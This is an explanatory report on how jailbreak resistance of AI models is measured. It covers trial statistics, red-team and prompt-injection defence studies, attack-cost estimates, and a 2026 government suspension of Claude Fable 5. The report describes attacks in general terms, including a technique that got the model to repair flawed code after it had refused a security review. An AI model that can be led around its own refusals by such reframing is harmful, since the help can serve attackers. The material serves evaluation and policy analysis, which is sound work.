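A jailbreak test doesn't have to meet the aviation standard, because one jailbreak rarely causes a disaster by itself and the developer can repair the weakness. A release condition might reasonably set a maximum jailbreak rate that a trial can demonstrate. Experience with software shows that a trial's length limits how low a rate it can demonstrate, and that a longer record of the same kind lowers that rate only slowly.

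The flat prior is open to criticism because it spreads its weight evenly over all rates, however high, so using it means assuming at the start that breaks are probably very frequent. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives more weight to low rates. With it, the chance of surviving becomes the square root of the earlier figure, or 71% for a period as long as the trial and 30% for one ten times as long. Someone with good independent reasons to expect a very low rate could be more confident still. But the UK team has broken every system it tested, which is a reason to expect the opposite.

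### When a clean result is strong evidence

Kaur approaches the question by comparing two possibilities, a higher rate of harmful answers *p*₁ and a lower rate *p*₀. A test of *n* independent prompts with no harmful answers multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by

((1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀))^*n*

Kaur applies this to a test the size of AdvBench, a widely used collection of 520 harmful prompts. If the two possible failure rates are 1% and 0.5%, a test with no failures lowers the odds of the higher rate relative to the lower by a factor of about 14. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, it lowers those odds by a factor of only 1.3. When the higher rate is below about 14 in a million and the lower is half of it, even 100,000 prompts with no failures would change the odds by less than a factor of two.

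The same reasoning applies to attacker-hours. After 3,000 hours with no successful break, the odds of a rate of one break per 1,000 hours against one per 2,000 fall by a factor of about 4.5. The odds of one per 100,000 against one per 200,000 fall by only 1.5%. Anthropic's bounty was therefore long enough to help distinguish between fairly high break rates, but almost useless for distinguishing between low ones.

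A better red team can provide more evidence than a longer test. In Kaur's example, a red-teaming campaign would break an unsafe system 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If the campaign fails, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to provide as much evidence about a harm rate of 0.1%. But if the campaign would break safe and unsafe systems equally often, its failure provides no evidence of safety.

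A high attack success rate doesn't make a red team's verdict valuable. The UK team has succeeded against every system it has tested, so its success doesn't help anyone choose between them. The useful measurement is how long it takes. A team of beginners would fail against almost every system, so its failures wouldn't help either. Anthropic's bounty participants fall between the two. They produced 13 serious breaks of the first-generation classifiers, so the trouble they had with later versions counts in those versions' favour.

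Kaur notes that a harmful answer testers can reproduce is strong evidence that the system can give it, while a trial in which every attack fails leaves open whether a better attack would have worked.

### Why the break rate isn't constant

All the attacker-hour figures rest on the assumption that every hour of attack is equally likely to produce a break. The February demonstration is good evidence against this, because all four breaks came in the last two of its seven days. If attackers had worked equally hard every day and breaks had come at a constant rate, the chance of that would have been (2/7)⁴, or less than 1%.

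The most likely reason is that the participants were learning, since they had to pass the levels one by one and the grader showed them which attempts worked. Anthropic also announced prizes on the third day, which may have drawn in more effort later in the week. If the trial had ended after five days, the result would have been about 2,600 hours with nobody past the eighth level. The formula above would then have given the system a 71% chance of lasting two more days, but four entrants beat it in that time.

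Automated attacks can show the opposite pattern. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) recorded how many rounds of revision an automated attacker needed to succeed. With one method, 247 of the 477 successes against Claude Fable 5 came in the first round, as did 364 of the 670 against Fable 5.1. By the third round, there were few new successes. A program that has already tried its best attacks may run for thousands of hours without finding anything, and those hours are little evidence that the model would resist an attacker who tries different ones.

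The average can also mislead when attackers differ in skill. Suppose that 100 people each spend 30 hours on a trial. One is an expert who finds a break every 30 hours on average, and the others have no chance of finding one. The trial has a 37% chance of ending without a break, in which case its organisers could report an upper bound of one break per 1,000 hours. That might be roughly right for the group as a whole, but the expert's rate is more than 30 times as high. Another 3,000 hours from beginners would halve the reported bound without making the system any harder for the expert to break.

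Attackers also share what they learn. If ten participants try the same published technique, the trial records ten people's hours but tests only one idea. Since others can copy a published jailbreak, the rate may be very low before the first break and very high after it, until the developer fixes the weakness.

Repairs complicate the count further, because they change the system being tested. Some of the hours the old version survived without a jailbreak are still relevant, but nobody has a good rule for how many. Restarting at zero would punish developers for fixing flaws, while keeping every hour would credit the new version with surviving attacks it never faced. Attacks also improve over time. Davies said his team had developed more sophisticated attacks each time defenders had made progress, so an hour of attack in 2026 is not equivalent to an hour in 2024.

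Long trials still have some value, because the 3/*n* bound describes how often a similar group, working in a similar way, would break the same system. The bound is unreliable for predicting what other people will achieve later with better methods, which is the prediction a release or training gate needs.

### Learning from near misses

A trial that records only breaks doesn't show how close attackers came. In the demonstration, four participants passed the eighth level and two others passed the seventh but not the eighth. If the four had also stopped after the seventh, the trial would have recorded no complete break, but six people one question short of success would still have been a clear warning.

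*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a more systematic way to use near misses. It estimates the probability that each prompt will produce a harmful answer, rather than recording only whether it did. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but the largest ones in a sample tend to rise in a regular way as the sample grows. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-100,000 chance, and the riskiest of 10,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. If the pattern continues, a service that receives ten million prompts should expect at least one with about a 10% chance.

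The researchers used real patterns of this kind, which are less tidy, to forecast behaviour across up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested. Such forecasts could give a warning long before the first harmful answer appears. But they depend on later prompts being similar to the tested ones, so they can't predict what happens when somebody invents a new technique.

### Measuring what an attack costs

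Recording how much work each break took also makes a trial more informative, because two attacks can have the same final success rate but differ greatly in the effort they require.

*Helpful to a Fault* (2026) adapts survival analysis, which medical researchers use to track how long patients live after a treatment. Instead of time, it counts the attack strategies that testers have tried on an AI agent. The discovery curve gives the probability that they have found a jailbreak after a given number of strategies. The area under the curve, up to a fixed number of strategies, summarises how early the jailbreaks come.

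In an invented example, testers try five strategies on two agents and end up jailbreaking each of them on 60% of tasks.

| Share of tasks jailbroken after | 1 strategy | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 50% | 55% | 58% | 60% | 60% | 2.83 |
| Agent B | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 1.35 |

Both agents would have the same ordinary success rate. The totals, which approximate the area under each curve, show that attacks on agent A succeed much sooner. The difference matters if the developer bans users after a few suspicious attempts, because most attackers of agent B would lose their accounts before they succeeded.

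Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI estimate the cost of finding a universal jailbreak by multiplying the price of one attempt, the number of candidate jailbreaks an attacker has to try, and the number of attempts each candidate takes. They assume the attacker saves money by first trying each candidate on eight harmful requests and dropping it if fewer than four succeed. The attacker then runs a full test of about 100 requests on the remaining candidates. This screening reduces the estimated cost of a chemical-weapons jailbreak for Grok 4.5 from $719 to $102. The researchers also adjust for candidates that are minor variations on one another, since these mostly exploit the same weakness.

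The figure of over $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol comes from the rule of three. When no candidate works, the researchers assume that as many as three might have. Suppose an attacker has tried 1,000 candidates at $40 each without success. Up to three in 1,000 could still work, so another attacker choosing at random from the same pool would need at least 333 tries on average, costing about $13,300. But this is a minimum for the average cost, and a lucky attacker could spend less. If three in every 1,000 candidates work, an attacker has a 26% chance of finding one in the first 100 tries, for $4,000 or less.

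The estimates also apply only to FAR.AI's pool of ready-made attacks and to an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools. The researchers consider them a good guide to which models are harder to break, but not to what breaking a model would cost attackers in general. When they varied the assumptions, the dollar figures changed a great deal but the ranking of the models stayed the same. The measure is therefore better suited to comparing a new model with its predecessor than to setting a pass mark in dollars.

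The cost of a break by human attackers depends on whose time is counted. In 1,736 hours of attacks on Anthropic's newest classifiers, participants found one serious break, and the person who found it spent 30 hours on it. At an assumed wage of $100 an hour, the break cost $173,600 counting everyone's time, or $3,000 counting only the finder's. The larger figure is a fair estimate for someone who hires similar people without knowing which of them will succeed. The smaller figure is closer to what it would cost the finder to do something similar again. A developer who reports only total hours will make the system look far more expensive to break than it is for the most capable attackers.

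Most of the dollar cost of an automated attack is the price the developer charges for using the model, so halving that price would roughly halve the cost of the attack even if the safeguards had not changed. A release condition based on cost would have to count attempts or hours as well as money, or a model could fail because it had become cheaper to use.

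## Why can a red team miss what attackers later find?

In July 2026, FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and found no universal jailbreak. But before GPT-5.6 launched, the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of its testing, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent. OpenAI fixed the jailbreaks that the institute reported, which may partly explain the difference, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

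A red team may find nothing because the defence is strong, or because the team used old attacks, lacked the right people, or tested a version that later changed. Even a good test goes out of date as attackers improve. The company that reports the result also has an interest in how it looks.

### Testing a defence with old attacks

Researchers often test a new defence on a fixed list of attacks that worked on earlier models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 published defences, using a large computing budget and attacks adapted to each defence. Most of the 12 had near-zero attack success rates in their inventors' own tests, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

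Two of the 12 were jailbreak defences, and the new attacks succeeded against them 98% and 100% of the time. The researchers tested the other ten against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material a model reads, such as an email, so that the model acts against its user. The table shows some of these results for two models.

| Defence | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adapted attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adapted attack |
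|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting (added instructions) | 0% | 47% | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (added instructions) | 0% | 69% | 21% | 95% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 0% | 81% | 15% | 90% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 49% | 0% | 71% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 0% | 75% | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 0% | 56% | 28% | 90% |
| MELON (second run as a check) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 89% |

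The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so a test that used only this attack would have given an unprotected model a perfect score. PIGuard did best on Gemini, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks the system completed from 74% to 39%.

The researchers also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants and a top prize of $8,000. People and the automated attack tried the same 29 scenarios. In every scenario, at least one person succeeded, while the automated attack succeeded in 69%. Three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the automated attack. The comparison favours the group, because many people worked on each scenario and the automated attack had only one run of up to 800 tries. The attacks were all prompt injections, so the gap may be different for jailbreaks.

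Fixed lists are still useful because they are easy to rerun. A developer can run one after every change or, like FAR.AI, compare models on equal terms. Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could fail, not what resources an attack would need, and their attacker could see the filters' scores, which a commercial service can hide. They didn't test the layered safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI use on their best models. Their results make a near-zero attack success rate on a fixed list very weak evidence that a model can resist an attacker who adapts, but they don't show that an attacker would beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems 90% of the time.

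### Who is on the team

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, red teams often miss bugs, particularly when they have limited access or resources. The report cites research in which red-teaming results also depended on who was on the team, their instructions, the number of rounds and the tools available to the model.

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six exercises on models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. Crowdsourced testers had limited time and tended to concentrate on areas where attacks were easy, so harder areas may have gone untested. Experts usually had more time and computing power, and they explored different risks in more detail. Some organisers stopped after one round, while others used the first round to decide what to attack next.

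A bounty with a narrow target avoids part of this problem, because participants must attack the chosen subjects to be paid. But its result covers only those subjects, and a short trial can still miss a slow attack. The person who found the only universal jailbreak of Anthropic's exchange classifier estimated that it took 100 hours. A trial that limited each participant to two 40-hour weeks would probably have missed it.

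Partway through its trials, Anthropic also raised the top prize to $35,000, paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for narrower ones, and gave participants sample questions with their marking schemes, which improved the submissions. Because some participants may not have been attacking the model at all, Anthropic counted queries only from people whose requests the classifiers blocked more than 5% of the time. Counting everyone's queries could overstate how hard people had tried.

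Nasr and colleagues' contest shows how unreliable a crowd's success rate can be. In one task on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 23.8% succeeded with the PromptGuard filter. This is probably because the people who attacked the two versions differed in skill or practice, rather than because the filter made the model easier to attack.

Results can vary even when the same person repeats the same attack, since a model may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) describes an attack success rate as specific to one session and suggests several runs for a rough benchmark.

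If a release depends on one red team failing to find a jailbreak, it depends partly on which team the developer chose. Experts outside Anthropic's bounty, for example, found universal jailbreaks that its participants had missed. Differences between teams matter less when the aim is to find weaknesses, because two teams that find different jailbreaks give the developer more to fix than two that find the same one.

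### Changes after the test

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) called the model's safeguards the company's strongest to date. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the UK AI Security Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every harmful cybersecurity request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* also reports. The institute therefore did not know whether the updates worked.

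Developers also loosen safeguards after a test. Anthropic loosened Claude Fable 5's biology blocks within months of its launch, so anyone who attacked the model before that change faced a stricter system than later attackers did.

Mistakes can weaken a system too, like the software bugs that acted as jailbreaks during Anthropic's trials. Anthropic therefore recommends testing the system end to end to check that it works consistently wherever the company deploys it.

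Replacing the model can also make an old result less relevant. Anthropic's newest published safeguards include a probe that reads the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5. A different model would need its own probe, so the 1,736 hours of attacks on the old system would be only indirect evidence about the new one.

Forbidding changes after a test would be worse, because the developer would have to leave known weaknesses unfixed. The institute's repeated rounds of testing on GPT-5.6 were better, since each round could test the repairs made after the previous one. But the institute found universal jailbreaks in every round, so fixing the reported ones had not made the system secure.

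### Attackers with better tools

A model may stay in service for a year after its test, and attackers will get better tools in that time. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) studied the effect of better tools by having language models attack other language models. The researchers removed the refusals from 22 models with public weights and had them attack 29 targets, in more than 600 pairings. The attackers tried to get answers to 50 harmful requests, usually with up to 25 attempts at each, and a request counted as a success if any attempt worked.

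The researchers measured each model's capability by its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Attackers with higher scores succeeded more often. The rank correlation was above 0.84 (the paper's introduction gives 0.88), where 1 would mean that ranking attackers by exam score and by success gave the same order. Scores in social sciences predicted success better than scores in science and engineering, perhaps because persuasion helps in an attack.

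For a given target, success depended on how far the attacker's ability exceeded the target's. The typical relationship was

ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)) = 1.73*g* − 0.79

where *s* is the attack success rate and *g* is the gap in capability. If *a* is the attacker's exam score and *t* is the target's, then

*g* = ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)) − ln(*t*/(1 − *t*))

Suppose a developer releases a model that scores 80% on the exam, and the best attacking model available scores 60%. The formula predicts that attacks will succeed about 8% of the time. If someone later publishes an attacking model that also scores 80%, the predicted rate rises to 31%, and with one that scores 90%, it rises to 65%, although the released model hasn't changed.

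Anyone who wants a test result to hold for a year therefore has to consider what models attackers will have by then. Panfilov and colleagues advise developers to retest their systems whenever someone releases a much stronger model with public weights.

The study also predicts that human red-teamers will become less effective once models surpass human ability. A human team might then find nothing because it was less capable than the model, while an attacker using a strong AI could still succeed. In Nasr and colleagues' contest, people as a group still did better than the automated attack.

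The formula is too rough to predict when a particular product will fail. Four early versions of Meta's Llama were much harder to break than expected from their exam scores, probably because of their safety training, though later versions fit the trend again. The targets also predate the layered classifiers that now protect the best systems. A specialised attacking model might do far better than expected from its exam score.

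Developers improve their defences too, so the UK team has needed longer to jailbreak some newer models. A developer that keeps repairing its system may stay ahead of attackers, but a test before release can't show that it will.

### Secrecy and self-grading

Outsiders often learn about a red team's findings only from the company that made the model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that many exercises are private and produce short summaries with too little detail for anyone to repeat the work. The organisers published examples of the harmful behaviour in only three of Feffer and colleagues' six cases, and in one of those three they released the full set of 38,961 attacks.

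In an August 2026 article for AI Frontiers, Gleave and Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, argued that company rules hide the extent of the problem. OpenAI's confidentiality agreement for its GPT-5.5 biology bounty covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Anthropic's bounty terms forbid participants from revealing jailbreaks without its consent, even after they have been fixed. Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may not be free to warn the other companies. Some skilled people may also refuse to sign, which would make a bounty less likely to find jailbreaks.

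The main argument for confidentiality is that criminals could use a published jailbreak before the company fixes it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, but they object to secrecy after the fix. Anthropic has tried looser terms for cyberattack jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can report one without a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. The company doesn't pay for these reports, and it set up the programme only after the US government had forced the model offline. It could argue that weapons research needs stricter terms, since a technique blocked on one model may still work on another.

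Companies also decide for themselves how serious a jailbreak is. Gleave wrote that they listen to FAR.AI but dispute the severity of its findings and set their own timetables for fixing them. A company that boasts that its model withstands attack has a reason to classify a universal jailbreak as a lesser one. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5.6 system card that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks, despite the UK institute's jailbreaks. OpenAI may be right, because monitoring can limit the harm from a jailbreak, but it was judging its own product.

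A developer can make its self-grading more credible by publishing its reasons. Anthropic did this after its public demonstration by describing the winning entries it hadn't counted as universal jailbreaks, so readers could disagree with its decisions. It has since worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a shared scale for the severity of cyberattack jailbreaks.

Other companies make it hard to report a jailbreak. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. Google says it does so because fixing these problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it relies instead on feedback buttons and forms in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. They also found no way to describe a technique through Google's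 forms.

In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI evidence that a universal jailbreak produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. The article suggests that fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from answering, because a record of the report could help someone prove negligence. A company that ignores such reports can end up with fewer jailbreaks on record than one that investigates them.

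Barton-Cooper and Gleave have both dealt with these companies as outside researchers, so they present one side of the dispute. But their argument about confidentiality is based largely on the companies' own published terms.

### What a successful attack proves

Testers who can reproduce a jailbreak have proved that the system they tested can give the forbidden answer. They still need to check the answer carefully, because automated graders make mistakes. Nasr and colleagues checked their automated attacks by hand, and in their contest human judges settled disputed results.

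A jailbreak doesn't prove that the answer would help an attacker. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* criticises red teams for stopping as soon as harmful text appears. Red teams rarely test whether a person could use the text, or how much the same person could have done with a web search.

A failed attack proves much less than a successful one. Nasr and colleagues write that a test can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken", so testers should try as hard as they can to break it. They recommend that companies tell human attackers which defences are in place. If hundreds of skilled people had that information, plenty of time and a large reward, and still found nothing, that would be good evidence about that version of the system at that time. If a fixed list of old attacks fails, that could be almost worthless as evidence, since every attack on one such list failed against GPT-5 Mini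 even though it had no defence.

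## What happened when a government made jailbreak resistance a condition of release?

On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the US government imposed export controls that made the company withdraw it. Officials said they acted because of a jailbreak. The government had never before limited the release of a leading AI model, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). The government also had no published standard for how well a model must resist jailbreaks, so while its model was offline, Anthropic had to find out what would satisfy officials.

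### Before the launch

In the weeks before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic reported that none of them found a universal jailbreak. It gave a separate figure for only one part of this work, an outside bounty that ran for more than 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak. By the rule of three, that result is consistent with a rate of up to one universal jailbreak per 333 hours. The public would spend that long attacking a popular model very soon after its release.

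Anthropic also disclosed in its launch announcement that the UK institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. The company began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to help it catch any jailbreaks that got through.

A wide safety margin let Anthropic launch Fable 5 when it did. Waiting for more precise biology safeguards would have delayed general access by weeks or months, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards*. But the margin also kept several independent organisations from fully evaluating the model, because Fable 5 refused some of their test prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, as *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes.

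Accounts differ on whether the government agreed to the launch. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company notified officials several times and heard no objection. Anthropic says it had explicit approval. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an administration official complained that the company knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. These accounts could all be true, since Anthropic had said publicly that it expected jailbreaks.

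A week before the launch, President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI. It set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI launches most capable GPT model after delayed rollout* (2026). The order ruled out compulsory licensing and called for more concrete release standards, which the government had not finished when Fable 5 came out.

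### The Amazon report

People claimed almost at once to have broken Fable 5. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, wrote that the restriction on cyberattacks had lasted only days, and readers credited the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator. Anthropic disputed that anyone had found anything serious. It said the possible jailbreaks it had seen produced harmless answers or minor findings that didn't draw on the model's unusual hacking ability.

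Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, also found a way round the cybersecurity safeguards and told Anthropic about it. Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic asked to review their unpublished report, gives the fullest description of it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with known security flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. After several more manual steps, the researchers had scripts that tested the repairs.

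In its first statement, on the night of the suspension, Anthropic said only that the technique identified a few minor, already known flaws. It later added that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day. According to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading company's models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, Axios reported.

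Officials spent hours on Friday, June 12, trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic says that at 1 p.m. they gave it 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. At 5:21 p.m., a letter arrived from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The letter gave no details of the security concern.

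US export rules treat giving technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and the order also covered its own foreign employees, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick to say the letter would have this effect, Lutnick said that was the goal, according to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

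### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

Officials reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak Fable 5 within days, so could foreign adversaries. They also considered the underlying model exceptional. One official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set.

The first argument is sound, since a hostile government can put far more effort into an attack than a few researchers at Amazon can. The second shows that a serious jailbreak of Fable 5 would matter more than a jailbreak of a weaker model. But neither shows that this jailbreak was serious, which depends on how much it would help an attacker who already had other tools.

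Anthropic tested this by giving the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws that the report said Fable 5 had found. Every model Anthropic tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the report's one exploit demonstration. On this evidence, the reported examples showed almost no capability gain.

These tests don't show what else the technique could do. The Amazon researchers used flaws that were already known or that they had planted themselves, and weaker models could find those too. A better test would have used code with flaws that only a model as capable as Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic said the technique exposed no such ability, but it published no test of this kind. A US official said the government ran its own tests, but it didn't publish the results either.

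Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, explained how the technique could help an attacker. A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker who reads the repair learns where the flaw was and could use that knowledge against systems still running the old code.

Moussouris accepted that the technique worked but denied that it was a bypass. People who defend software need a model to repair flaws, explain why the repair matters and test it, and she thought Fable 5 had done this. She wrote that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying to fix it would only make the model worse for defenders. She had seen the same problem in 2013, when an international agreement on "intrusion software" was worded so broadly that it accidentally restricted the reporting of security flaws.

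By the usual definition this was still a jailbreak, because Fable 5 refused the direct request and then gave much the same help in another form. Whether the safeguards should have covered that help is a separate question. Anthropic called the jailbreak "narrow" on June 12 and put it in the less serious "minor" category on June 30. Within three weeks, the same finding had been described as a threat to national security, a narrow jailbreak, a minor jailbreak and no jailbreak at all, and there was no agreed scale for choosing between these descriptions.

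### The experts' letter

On June 14, a group led by Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, published an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They addressed it to Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. By the next day, about 100 security professionals from companies including Nvidia, Google and Adobe had signed it.

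The letter's signatories conceded that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws, but said they "are not uniquely good at these tasks". Security teams were already using other models for the same work, and the signatories argued that withdrawing the best one would hurt those teams while adversaries kept improving. They also noted that Fable 5's safeguards were so strict that security workers joked about them on launch day. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* adds that the order left out OpenAI's Daybreak, which offers similar help with finding and repairing flaws.

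The letter is good evidence of what other models could do, since the signatories worked with them every day. It is weaker evidence about the Amazon report, because Moussouris said her colleagues had not read it, and she seemed to be the only outside expert who had. An article in The Atlantic, quoted in Willison (2026), *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”*, reports that Anthropic chose her, although she said it wasn't paying her. The administration distrusted her for political reasons, and one official called the choice of reviewer a further irritant.

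### What did officials want?

Officials gave several different answers to this question in the first week. On June 12 they told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. In Axios' *Scoop*, published that night, one official said the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences. Over the weekend David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the problem was serious but "should be easily resolved".

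Press accounts then described a much stricter demand, that Anthropic build safeguards for Fable 5 that nobody could bypass. In reporting this demand, Herrera and Nolan noted that many security experts think every current model can be jailbroken in some way and that no one knows how to fix this. A source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that an "attitude fix" might be enough if perfect resistance proved impossible.

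Anthropic could meet only some of these demands. It could block the reported technique within weeks, but it could not strengthen the government's computer systems, and no developer could prove that no jailbreak existed. Anthropic argued that requiring every developer to recall a product over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Given the UK institute's record against earlier models, this was a fair description of the strictest demand's effect.

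Some officials' concerns had little to do with jailbreaks. Anthropic had been in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. The administration also objected that Anthropic had given Mythos to a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. Anthropic says it cut the company off promptly when asked. According to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan, the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. The Amazon report may therefore have triggered a decision that parts of the government already favoured.

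### How the suspension ended

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington over the weekend of June 13. By June 16 the talks had reached an impasse. On June 18, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal that included a way to judge how serious future jailbreaks were. On June 26 the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned to the public on July 1.

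The main technical change was the new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic said that in the remaining cases the answer might not contain enough detail to help an attacker. The company admitted that the classifier would also block more harmless requests during ordinary programming, but didn't say how many more.

A US official told Axios that the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, rejected the first version of Anthropic's repair and asked for more changes. The heads of various agencies then approved the result one by one. Neither Anthropic nor the government has published which tests the first version failed or the final one passed.

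Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most advanced future models and their safeguards, and to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks. It offered staff and computing power for joint research. Early access might prevent another recall by letting officials raise objections before the public starts using a model. But Anthropic didn't promise to hold a model back if the testers found a jailbreak, and the government didn't say what finding would lead it to ask Anthropic to do so.

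This was far less than safeguards that nobody could bypass. In the same announcement, Anthropic repeated that full resistance is probably impossible and predicted many minor jailbreaks and some narrow harmful ones. It also wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the researchers meant both sets, as the wording suggests, the government had suspended a model whose safeguards its own testers rated very highly.

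The repair probably did little to limit attackers, because blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which could do the same tasks in Anthropic's own tests. Attackers could get the same help from Opus 4.8 unless its own safeguards stopped them. Moussouris was wrong that nothing could block the behaviour, but largely right to predict that blocking it would make the model less useful to defenders. The day after Fable 5 returned, she argued in a post that it was still slowing defenders down.

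### The same government and other models

While Fable 5 was offline, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had made such a request before a launch. OpenAI complied on June 26, though it said it would have preferred a different kind of release. CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions, and OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9.

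The jailbreak evidence against GPT-5.6 was worse than that against Fable 5. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk* reports that the universal jailbreaks the UK institute found before the launch worked during long tasks, such as finding flaws and developing exploits, and seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI wrote that, besides fixing reported jailbreaks, it had used more than 700,000 hours of chip time to search automatically for universal ones.

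| Model | Jailbreaks known at the time | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | A universal one for cyberattacks, with a repair that the UK institute could not check | Left it on the market |
| Claude Fable 5 | One disputed narrow or minor one | Imposed export controls for 18 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Universal ones for cyberattacks in every round, with repairs for those reported | Asked for a limited release, which lasted 13 days |

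Differences in capability explain some of this. GPT-5.5 was weaker than the Mythos models, and officials had said their concern began at the Mythos level. Capability differences explain less about GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version. OpenAI described it as competitive with the earlier Mythos Preview on one hacking benchmark, and Fortune (2026) reported that it seemed only slightly behind Mythos 5.

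The order of events matters too, because OpenAI could repair its model before the public had it, while Anthropic's was already on the market when Amazon's report reached the White House. OpenAI had also just seen what happened to a competitor that officials considered dismissive, and it agreed to the limited release. Officials haven't said how much weight they gave each of these factors, which makes it harder for a company to predict their next decision.

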